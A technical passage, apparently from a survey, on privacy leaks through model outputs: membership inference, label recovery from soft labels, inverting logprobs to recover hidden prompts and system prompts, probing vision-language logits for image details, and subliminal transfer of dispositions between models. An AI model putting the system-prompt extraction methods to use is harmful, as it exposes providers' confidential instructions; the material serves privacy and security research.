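Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if few candidates are members. If an attack finds a share TPR of members and wrongly flags a share FPR of non-members, and a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, then the proportion of flagged records that really are members is

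$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Given LiRA's result on CIFAR-10, a candidate flagged as a member has a 99% chance of being one if half the candidates are members, but only a 46% chance if 1% are. An attacker who suspects one particular person is usually closer to the second case.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on better-trained models. On a CIFAR-10 baseline that followed the original set-up, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Standard techniques against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and starting from a model pretrained on a larger image collection reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and 97.0%, respectively.

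An attacker also can't measure the false-positive rate on someone else's model, so they have to set the threshold using shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues found that these thresholds transferred poorly to well-trained models. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the CIFAR-10 models trained with the techniques against overfitting, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. The list of flagged records also changed considerably when they repeated the procedure with different random seeds, though the ranking of records by vulnerability was steadier.

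To get a rough warning without running an attack, a provider can divide the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on training data. In Jebreel and colleagues' experiments, this ratio was 71 for the baseline CIFAR-10 model and 1.9 after the changes to reduce overfitting, and it closely tracked LiRA's success. The gap between accuracy on training data and on new data is less useful, since Carlini, Chien and colleagues found that one model could be a hundred times more vulnerable than another with the same gap.

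Unusual records can be easy to detect even when the test's average success rate is low. When Carlini, Chien and colleagues added images with random wrong labels to the training set, the gap in scores between models trained with and without an image was much larger for these images than for ordinary ones. In a medical dataset, the people with the most unusual records are probably also the easiest to detect.

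### What the non-target values add

LiRA computes its score from only the target's probability, yet it beat two attacks that used every class. Comparing a record with its own shadow models evidently helped more than having the rest of the distribution. Non-target values can still help by making the score more precise and by providing a signal of their own.

Precision matters because many training examples get probabilities very close to 1. If an interface rounds to four decimals, then 0.99996 and 0.99999 both appear as 1.0000, although their scores are 10.1 and 11.5. Ordinary computer arithmetic causes the same problem at higher confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues avoid it by adding up the non-target probabilities directly instead of subtracting the target's probability from 1:

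$$\phi = \log p_{\text{target}} - \log\sum_{i\neq\text{target}} p_i$$

This is the same score in exact arithmetic, but in practice how it was computed made a large difference at low false-positive rates, even between versions with similar average performance.

The gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit worked about as well for this as the full vector. Two logprobs are enough to calculate that gap, because the additive constant cancels. If an interface returns only tokens but allows logit bias, the binary search described earlier finds the gap in about 27 queries. A caller may therefore still be able to compute LiRA's score when the interface hides everything but the chosen answer.

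Whether the division of probability among the wrong classes reveals anything further is harder to establish. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, compared three kinds of reply:

- the full vector of probabilities
- the probability of the true class alone
- a *prediction set*, which lists every class above a certain probability without giving the values

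They measure an attack's success by the attacker's *advantage*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In simulations with ten classes, the full vector gave the largest advantage, followed by the true class's probability and then the prediction set. They also derived upper limits on the advantage. If models that haven't seen a record give its true class 50% on average, and models that have seen it give 60%, the advantage is at most about 0.75 with the full vector and 0.46 with the true class's probability alone. These limits are loose, since the best possible attack on the true class's probability reaches only about 0.18 under the same assumptions.

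In the approximate version of the limits, one term of the squared advantage is $K-1$ times as large for the full vector, where $K$ is the number of classes. This suggests that the non-target values matter more when there are many classes.

The result assumes that a record's probabilities vary between models according to a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to model random lists that add up to one. Zhu and colleagues keep the sum of its parameters the same for members and non-members. Raising the true class's share of that sum then makes the probabilities of the wrong classes more uneven, which gives the attacker a second clue. It is unclear whether real classifiers behave this way, because the published checks on two image collections compare the assumed distribution with real data only for the true class's probability. The ranking of the three replies is plausible, since an attacker can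 always ignore extra information, but how much the full vector helps in practice remains uncertain.

### When the interface returns only a label

A single label gives an attacker little to work with. The obvious test is to call a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training data} - \text{accuracy on new data}}{2}$$

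A model that gets all its training examples and 70% of new ones right would give an accuracy of 65%.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues did better by measuring how much they could change an input before its label changed. In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector. In the logistic regression from the previous section, with weights 2 and −1, an input with log-odds of 1 lies $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, from the boundary, and one with log-odds of 2 lies twice as far away. Finding this distance therefore reveals the same information as the confidence score. Deep networks aren't linear, but they behave roughly linearly close to the data. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) describes the intuition behind these attacks, which is that members are harder to push across the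 boundary than non-members.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured a record's distance from the decision boundary with an algorithm that starts from a misclassified input and moves along the boundary towards the record. They also tried two less demanding methods, adding random noise and testing rotated or shifted copies of an image. The boundary method was at least as accurate as an earlier attack that used the full confidence vector, and a combination of methods was more accurate. On datasets other than images, using 10,000 noisy queries per record gave accuracy within four percentage points of the confidence attack's. The method also worked against defences that disguise the probabilities but leave the labels unchanged.

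An image classifier that returns only labels can still reveal whether an image was in its training data, though the attack takes many more queries. But the models Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested were small and heavily overfitted. The CIFAR-10 models, for example, were trained on between 100 and 10,000 images. The study also reported average accuracy, the measure that made the fixed loss threshold look better than it was. LiRA came later, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can succeed at very low false-positive rates.

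### Language models and surprising tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a document, so there is much more output to test. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% Prob, a score that averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage (they used the lowest 20%). They reasoned that a text the model hasn't seen will probably contain a few very unlikely tokens, while a text from its training data will contain fewer. The average AUC was 0.72. *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen text, so guessing gives 0.5.

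A later version, Min-K%++, also uses the non-target probabilities. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets out, it compares the log-probability of each token with the log-probabilities of the entire vocabulary at that position:

$$s_t = \frac{\log p(x_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.3. If a single other token has the remaining 0.7, the score is −1.53, because the other token is more likely. If 70 other tokens have 0.01 each, the score is +1.53, because the actual token is 30 times as likely as any other token. The actual token's probability alone can't distinguish these cases.

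Whether the scores work depends heavily on the test data. WikiMIA, a common benchmark, separates members from non-members by the date of the events their Wikipedia pages describe. Pages about recent events differ from older ones in many ways, so a method can appear to detect membership when it only detects the text's age. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Duan and colleagues among the studies that exposed this flaw. Methods with reported AUCs of around 0.8 often barely beat guessing when members and non-members came from the same distribution.

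MIMIR, another benchmark, is a harder test because, as *Gap-K%* (2026) explains, it keeps the differences between the two groups as small as possible. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives results for Pythia, a family of open models, on several types of text. These are the AUCs for the version with 12 billion parameters:

| Text | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
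|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.575 | 0.603 |
| Web pages | 0.527 | 0.542 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Code (GitHub) | 0.830 | 0.815 |

Using the whole vocabulary improved results by at most three points and made them slightly worse on code. With a much smaller 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the AUC on code dropped from 0.736 to 0.512. The non-target values clearly carry some signal, but on ordinary prose it is far too weak to support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular document.

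Researchers have also looked for the signal in particular parts of the output. *Gap-K%* measures how far the actual token's probability falls below that of the most likely token. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal is much stronger at positions where the model's top prediction is wrong than where it is right. An attacker needs only the most likely token at each position to find these errors.

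### Stronger attacks on language models

The weak results could mean that the attacks were too simple, since none used shadow models trained with and without the text. Hayes and colleagues tested this by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. They trained each model for one pass over its data, using a standard rule to choose the amount of data for the model's size. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each attack.

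LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, for the model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Adding shadow models beyond about 128 did not help. These results make it unlikely that an attack that uses less compute would do much better on models trained this way, although the experiments don't cover models as large as those companies now sell.

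Texts were much easier to detect when the model had trained on them repeatedly. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 when trained once on all its data, and 0.744 when trained twice on half of it. Another model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Texts that came late in training were also easier to detect, and longer texts often were too. A company that trains a model with many passes over a small set of private documents therefore has more reason to worry than one would conclude from these averages.

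Hayes and colleagues also found that LiRA achieved an AUC of 0.678 with the loss, but only 0.576 with logits averaged over the text. Raw logits contain more information than probabilities, but the loss probably worked better because it uses softmax to compare a logit with the others at the same position, and a logit means little without that comparison.

Strong evidence about a large collection is possible even when results for single documents are near random, as the provenance test described earlier showed by combining millions of passages.

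Detecting that a text was in the training data is also different from recovering it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, rated most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to continue with the next 50. Even for the training text the model was most likely to reproduce, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the passage at least once.

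### Recovering labels that a student never saw

Soft labels can pass on specific facts that a teacher has memorised, including facts about examples outside the student's training set. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed this by training a small network to memorise the labels of points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. They then trained a student on 60% of the points. The student got about 30% of the remaining points right when trained on hard labels, which is no better than guessing, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's soft labels.

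Since the labels were random, the student could not have worked out the missing ones from the points themselves, so the information must have come from the teacher. To memorise a point, the teacher has to bend its decision boundaries around that point, which also changes the probabilities it gives neighbouring points. With a larger network and 20 possible labels instead of three, the student's accuracy on the missing points was about 66%, compared with 6% for a student trained on hard labels.

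The student must be given the missing points and recovers only their labels, so the experiment doesn't show how to reconstruct an unknown record. An outsider who has a record and access to the teacher can get the label by querying the teacher directly. The leak matters more when a provider publishes soft labels for part of a dataset but doesn't offer the model, or blocks queries about certain records. Someone who had patients' test results could then try to recover their diagnoses from soft labels for other patients.

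### How many soft labels identify the teacher

For a linear teacher, the mechanism is the same as for extracting a logistic regression. In the earlier example, the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −1. If the model had also memorised a label for the input (2, 1), anyone who knew these values could calculate the input's log-odds as 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and recover the label.

Behrens and Zdeborová work out when this succeeds for a teacher with $d$ weights that memorises $n$ random labels, of which the student sees a share $\rho$. Two limits matter:

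$$\rho n \geq d \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \leq 2d$$

The first requires the student to have at least as many soft labels as there are weights. The second is a classical result on how many random labels a linear classifier can memorise when $d$ is large. Both can hold only if $\rho$ is at least one half, so full recovery requires soft labels for at least half of the teacher's data.

If a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised 2,000 records and a student sees 80% of them, the student has 1,600 soft labels, just enough to solve for the weights and recover the other 400 labels. In the experiments, recovery became almost perfect at about 2,016 records, very close to the predicted 2,000. With fewer records, the student still did somewhat better than guessing. With more than about 3,100, the teacher could no longer memorise them all.

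More classes help the student. The measured limits imply that the number of records needed to identify the teacher stays roughly constant as the number of classes grows, because each soft label also gets longer. The number of records the teacher can memorise grows almost in proportion to the number of classes.

Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. Some students memorised the soft labels they were given and learned only a little about the missing records. Others found weights that matched the teacher on every input, and their accuracy on the missing records jumped to 100% during training. In between, students had too many soft labels to memorise but too few to identify the teacher, and giving them more data at first made them perform worse.

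### Which part of the soft label carries the memory

Behrens and Zdeborová used networks with 100 classes to find where soft labels carry memorised information about a class. When they removed every example of one class from the student's training set, the student still classified most of those examples correctly, much as Hinton and colleagues' student recognised threes without having seen any in training. But when they kept the examples and set that class's probability to zero in the soft labels of all other classes, accuracy on the class collapsed. The memorised information about a class was therefore largely in the probabilities it received on examples of other classes.

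Setting just the smallest of the 100 values in every soft label to zero made a student that would otherwise have matched the teacher perform worse, and removing more values quickly lowered its performance further. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that top-k outputs may transmit memorised information less well than full soft labels. But part of the drop may come from using zeros, which train the student to treat those classes as impossible. Treating the missing values as unknown might reduce the drop.

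Temperature also had a strong effect. Higher temperatures made students copy the teacher's whole function, while lower ones made them learn mainly the correct classes. An outsider who has the teacher's probabilities at sufficient precision can convert them to any temperature before training a student.

### Memory and understanding in an arithmetic task

Random labels are an artificial case, so Behrens and Zdeborová also used a task with a rule. The model had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the teacher, a small transformer, trained on 30% of them. Such a model first memorises its training pairs and learns the rule only much later. They stopped training at different times to get two teachers that had mostly memorised the pairs and one that had learned the rule.

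Students trained on part of each teacher's data were tested on two groups of new pairs. The first came from the rest of the teacher's training data, and the second had been seen by neither model. At a temperature of 10, students of the teacher that had memorised most did better on the first group. With enough soft labels, they got every pair in that group right but did no better than their teacher on the second, so they had learned the teacher's memorised answers without learning to add. The difference between the two groups could also serve as a membership test, since it shows which pairs the teacher had trained on.

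At a temperature of 0.1, students given enough examples discovered the rule whether or not their teacher had. The soft labels that passed on the most memorised information therefore also kept students from discovering the rule when their teacher had only memorised.

### The test with GPT-2

The largest experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with an added classification layer. The teacher learned to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 classes chosen at random. Students of the same design then trained on the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

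| Share of sequences with soft labels | Accuracy on the remaining sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. Behrens and Zdeborová found no settings in which a student recovered all the missing labels. The experiment also favoured the student, which had the teacher's architecture, started from a pretrained model as the teacher did, and received complete soft labels for 1,000 classes. The researchers didn't test how regularisation affects the leak, or what happens when a model learns general patterns and individual facts from the same natural data, as commercial language models do.

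## Recovering hidden prompts and image details

Training shapes a model's weights, which stay the same between queries, but the input changes with every query and affects the outputs far more directly. A caller often doesn't know the whole input, because the provider has put a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) before the caller's message or someone else uploaded the photograph the model is describing.

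A model computes the next token's scores from a hidden vector. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones in every layer, so this vector can reflect the system prompt, the conversation so far and any image, including details irrelevant to the next word.

Morris and colleagues tested how far into a text a single word still affects a model's predictions. In each of 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word near the beginning with a synonym and compared Llama 2's next-token probabilities with and without the change. Later in the text, the KL divergence between the two distributions could fall to zero while some bits of the stored probabilities still differed. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, so the remaining differences were mostly in the unlikely ones.

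In theory, different prompts almost surely produce different output probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) showed this by extending a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden vectors. In practice, short prompts can be recovered almost perfectly by an attacker who has the last layer's hidden vectors at every position. With this access, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) exactly recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts to GPT-2. An API caller gets much less information and has to learn from examples how to map outputs back to prompts.

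### Training an inverter

*Language model inversion* means recovering a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. Morris and colleagues gave 2.33 million prompts to Llama 2 and recorded its probabilities for the next token after each one. They then trained a second model, the *inverter*, to reconstruct the prompts from those probabilities. An attacker can create the training data with their own prompts, and needs the distribution for the secret prompt only after the inverter is trained.

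The inverter was T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another. T5 takes a sequence of 768-number vectors as input, so the researchers split the 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and used small networks to convert each piece into one vector.

The table shows results for Llama 2 Chat on prompts that the inverter was not trained on. *Token F1*, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of recovered tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of the true prompt's tokens that the inverter recovered.

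| What the attacker uses | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution for one token | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Text of the reply | 0.0% | 65.1 |
| Best of 20 messages asking for the prompt | 0.0% | 32.9 |

For top-k probabilities, Morris and colleagues ran a smaller test, with a smaller inverter and prompts of at most 16 tokens:

| Probabilities available | Token F1 |
|---|---|
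| 1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 60.1 |

The inverter did no better with ten probabilities than with one, and with so few it was probably just producing typical prompts. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter given only those lost about a third of its score. An interface that returns 20 logprobs for a single position would therefore be of little use to this method, unless the caller can recover the rest with logit bias.

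The inverter recovered a prompt's topic better than its details. It turned a question about the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament into one about Texas hold'em, and replaced *Of Mice and Men* with *The Catcher in the Rye*. When the researchers put personal details into prompts, it recovered 76% to 87% of countries but only 3% to 6% of first names and under 2% of last names.

These rates depend heavily on the inverter and its training. In the smaller test, enlarging the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters improved its results considerably. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of inverter with only 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections. It recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly, while an inverter given the replies recovered 4.0%. An attacker with few training examples may therefore do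 better with text than with a single distribution.

### Following the model for several tokens

The first token of a reply may have little to do with most of the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduced PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which uses the distributions for many consecutive tokens. Collecting and storing that many full distributions would be impractical, so PILS compresses them first.

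The compression uses the fact that a model with $d$ hidden dimensions can vary its logits in only $d$ independent directions. Let $w_i$ be the output layer's row for token $i$, $h$ the hidden vector, and $r$ any token chosen as a reference. Subtracting the reference token's logprob cancels the additive constant:

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

Each such difference is a linear equation in the $d$ entries of $h$. With $d$ independent differences, the caller has all the information in $h$, so the rest of the distribution adds nothing. The caller doesn't need the weights, because the inverter can learn to use these differences directly.

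In the toy model from the section on weights, the rows for tokens A to D were (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). With D as the reference, the hidden vector (1, 2) gives differences of 1 for A and 3 for C, which are enough to work out both of its entries. A and B would not be enough, because the difference for B is always twice the difference for A. PILS guards against such cases by using 100 more tokens than necessary and choosing them at random.

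For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attacker would need about 4,600 logprobs per step instead of the full distribution of 100,277, so 21 tokens would take fewer values than one full distribution.

The next table compares exact prompt recovery from Llama 2 Chat. The inverters were trained on prompts like those in the first column, and the other two columns show results on kinds of prompts they weren't trained on. The text-only method is output2prompt, from 2024.

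| What the inverter receives | General instructions | Coding requests | Requests to an assistant, some harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Logprobs for 1 token | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Logprobs for 16 tokens | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Logprobs for 32 tokens, after training on 16 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Logprobs for 64 tokens, after training on 32 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

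An inverter trained on 16 tokens performed better when given 32. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5 to 27 points, but the detailed results for exact recovery vary more widely, from 0.2 points for assistant requests to Llama 3 to 33.3 for coding requests to Llama 2 Chat. Longer replies help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. Llama 2 Chat often starts with a polite phrase before restating the task, which may explain the large gain for coding requests.

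System prompts were much harder to recover. PILS reached token F1 scores of 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7. Ye and colleagues' method, which takes only text as input but needs the model's weights, recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly, and none of the other methods they tested recovered any exactly. An attacker would probably learn roughly what a system prompt contains, but not its exact wording.

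PILS also works poorly on models it wasn't trained on. An inverter trained on Llama 2 had a token F1 of 37.7 when applied to Mistral 7B, compared with 61.0 for the text-only method. Logprobs apparently reflect peculiarities of each model, while different models' replies to the same prompt are more alike.

### How much logprobs still add to text

On general instructions, logprobs for 16 tokens nearly doubled the rate of exact prompt recovery from Llama 2 Chat, from 21.1% to 40.5%. For the base model, which has had no chat training, the rate rose only from 41.0% to 44.7%. Base models often repeat their prompt word for word, so the logprobs have less to add.

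Text-only methods have improved since then. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a new model, the inverter, to write text backwards. They had the target model generate text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, reversed that text, and trained the inverter on it to predict the previous token. After further training on 400 real prompts and the target's replies, the inverter could start at the end of a reply and continue backwards into the prompt.

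For Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, PTP scored 64.8 on exact match and 63.6 on token F1. These figures can't both have their usual meaning. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than the percentage of perfect recoveries. The exact-match score probably counts matching tokens instead of whole prompts, so it can't be compared with PILS's rates, which were also measured on different prompts.

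Suhail and colleagues compared PTP with output2prompt on the same prompts. PTP was much better at recovering the exact tokens, with a token F1 of 63.6 against 21.0, but output2prompt's reconstructions were slightly closer in meaning, scoring 89.4 against 86.1 on semantic similarity. PTP's results fell sharply when the target was Llama 2 Chat, whose vocabulary differs from the inverter's. No one has tested PTP and PILS on the same model and prompts, so how much logprobs add to the best text-only method is unknown.

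Many replies together can reveal a system prompt even if none of them mentions its subject. Hu and colleagues point out that the true prompt $s^*$ is the one that makes a model's replies least surprising on average. For a candidate prompt $s$, the average surprise is

$$H(p_{s^*}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s)$$

The first term is the same for all candidates, and the second is zero only if the candidate produces the same distributions as the true prompt. In one experiment, a model with a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal produced 10,000 continuations of number sequences. A search for the best-fitting prompt identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The search requires the model's weights, but the only data it needs from the service under attack is sampled text.

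### What a one-word answer reveals about an image

Unlike a prompt, which is a short text, an image can contain any number of details unrelated to the question. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measures how many of these details remain in the scores. The researchers showed images to three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B) and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was in the image.

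Some of the images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, such as a yellow sphere or a grey rubber cube. Others were ordinary photographs from the MSCOCO collection. The researchers also blurred images or added noise, which tended to change the answer from yes to no.

They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the image from the model's numbers. Most were linear. All versions of an image stayed in the same part of the data, so no probe could succeed by remembering images from its training. The probes received one of three kinds of input:

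- **Hidden states**, the model's internal vectors, taken from whichever layer worked best.
- **Tuned-lens trajectories.** A *tuned lens* translates each layer's hidden state into the logits that the model seems to be heading towards. The trajectory records how the scores for "yes" and "no" develop from layer to layer.
- **Final logits** for a fixed list of tokens that had reached high scores in the training data.

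To imitate a typical API, the researchers also kept only the 20 highest logits in each reply and replaced the others with the lowest of those 20. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR. The target is the object in the question. Higher is better for colour and size, and lower is better for the last column, which gives the average error in the number of other objects.

| What the probe receives | Target colour | Target size | Error in number of other objects |
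|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Only the top 20 logits visible | 0.37–0.48 | 0.63–0.67 | 1.55–1.67 |
| About as many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Hidden states | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

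The models have 33 to 41 layers, so a few dozen logits revealed the target's colour almost as well as the hidden states did. The trajectory contains as many numbers as the row with twice as many logits as layers, but it requires access to the model's internals. It revealed less about colour than the final logits did and slightly more about the other objects.

The colour result is less worrying than it looks, because the question could name the colour, as in "yellow sphere", and the probe may then be recovering it from the question rather than the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated properties the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes were more accurate on the mentioned properties, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones well, using about half as many logits as the model has layers. The logits for a question about a blue cylinder can thus reveal whether the cylinder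 is large or small.

The logits revealed less about background objects. The researchers tested four more properties of these objects: colour, size, material and shape. With fifteen times as many logits as layers, probes for Qwen3-VL-8B reached 72% to 75% accuracy on two of the properties, but no better than 51% on the other two, where guessing gives 50%. With only the top 20 logits visible, accuracy did not exceed 56% on any of the four.

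For photographs, the researchers tested whether probes could detect a person in the picture when the question was about something else. Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states were right 94% of the time. Accuracy was between 52% and 58% with only the top 20 logits visible, 73% with about 70, and 92% with several hundred. Some of this accuracy may come from the question, since a photograph that contains a skateboard is likely to contain a person too.

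The attack needs few queries. On two CLEVR properties, probes trained on 100 queries did better than chance, even with only the top 20 logits, and improved little beyond about 5,000 queries. An attacker can make these queries with their own labelled images, then apply the probe to a single reply about someone else's image. The simulated API returned raw logits, whereas real APIs return logprobs, which lack the additive constant, so results on real APIs could differ somewhat.

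### What a probe proves

A successful probe proves that information can be decoded from the numbers, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues could predict properties of objects that shouldn't affect the answer and, by their account, didn't change the probability of "yes" or "no". To find out whether a model relies on the colour of a background cube, one would have to change only that colour and see whether the answer changes.

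A detail that an outsider can decode from a model's scores raises a privacy concern even if the model doesn't use it to make decisions. But someone who suspects that a model treats people differently by race needs evidence that race affects its decisions, because a model could encode race in its scores without using it.

A probe, like an inversion, may fail only because of the method used, not because the information is missing. Fedzechkina and colleagues used a linear probe to detect people in photographs from Qwen3-VL-8B's trajectories of "yes" and "no", and it was 75% accurate. A small neural network reached 90% accuracy on the same trajectories.

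### Who reads the scores

Recovering these details is a leak only if the person reading the logits didn't supply the whole input. Someone who uploads their own photograph and asks about a bicycle already knows whether there is a person in it. But a customer who queries a product with a secret system prompt isn't supposed to see that prompt. Ye and colleagues describe another case, in which several parties each run some of a model's layers. The party with the last layers sees the output but isn't supposed to see the user's prompt.

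Stored scores can create the same problem. Suppose a company checks uploaded photographs for weapons, deletes the pictures and keeps the top 20 logprobs in a log that its contractors can read. The log may still contain hints about who or what was in the pictures. Keeping only the yes-or-no answers would remove most of that risk.

An attacker can usually gather more evidence about a system prompt than about a photograph. The prompt stays the same, so evidence accumulates over as many messages as the provider allows. Someone reading a log usually has only one set of scores per photograph and can't query the model again about it.

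## How a model's dispositions pass through unrelated outputs

An inverter or a probe turns a model's scores into something a person can read. In subliminal learning, a disposition passes from teacher to student without that step. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in language models and in a small image classifier, where the effect is easier to explain.

### Three logits with no meaning

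The classifier is the digit recogniser mentioned earlier. It has two hidden layers of 256 units, ten class logits, and three auxiliary logits with no assigned meaning. Teacher and student start from the same random weights, and the student learns to match the trained teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise. It is not trained on any digit images or on the teacher's class probabilities, whereas the student in Hinton's omitted-digit experiment was trained on images of the other digits and the teacher's class probabilities for them.

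In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the experiment with 100 random seeds. The students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The students matched the auxiliary logits after softmax, which removes the additive constant, so each noise image gave them only two independent numbers.

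Training the student changes the shared hidden layers but not the weights that turn the hidden vector into class logits, because the student's loss doesn't involve those weights.

### Why one step moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that the student takes one sufficiently small gradient descent step to match the teacher's outputs. That step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever inputs the student trains on.

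The argument is short if the teacher's own change is also small. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how each auxiliary logit responds to each weight at the shared starting point. The teacher's auxiliary logits $a_T$ then differ from the student's initial ones, $a_0$, by about $J\Delta_T$. With a squared-error loss and a step size of $\eta$, the student's weights change by

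$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top(a_T - a_0) \approx \eta J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Suppose there is one auxiliary logit, and its slopes with respect to two weights are 1 and 2. If training changed the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1, the logit rose by 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.05 and 0.1. The inner product of the teacher's and student's changes is positive (0.025), so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher's weights had changed by 0.2 and −0.1 instead, the logit would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed.

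If the teacher took one small gradient step on its digit loss, its update $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. The student's step then also lowers the digit loss, or at least doesn't raise it, even though the student was never trained on digit images.

The argument fails when the models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs largely reflects their different starting weights rather than what the teacher learned. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on the auxiliary logits of a teacher with a different random initialization, and the students' accuracy stayed at chance.

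The theorem also covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. A teacher that has moved further from its starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

### Longer training and different starting weights

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts. At each step, they compared the student's update with the update that would most improve its digit classification. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, the alignment averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit classification, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. Almost everything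 the student learned about digits therefore came from this small overlap.

*Liminal training* is a defence that keeps the student's outputs close to their starting values early in training, then gradually relaxes the constraint. In tests, it delayed the learning but did little to prevent it, and the students still reached 49.0%.

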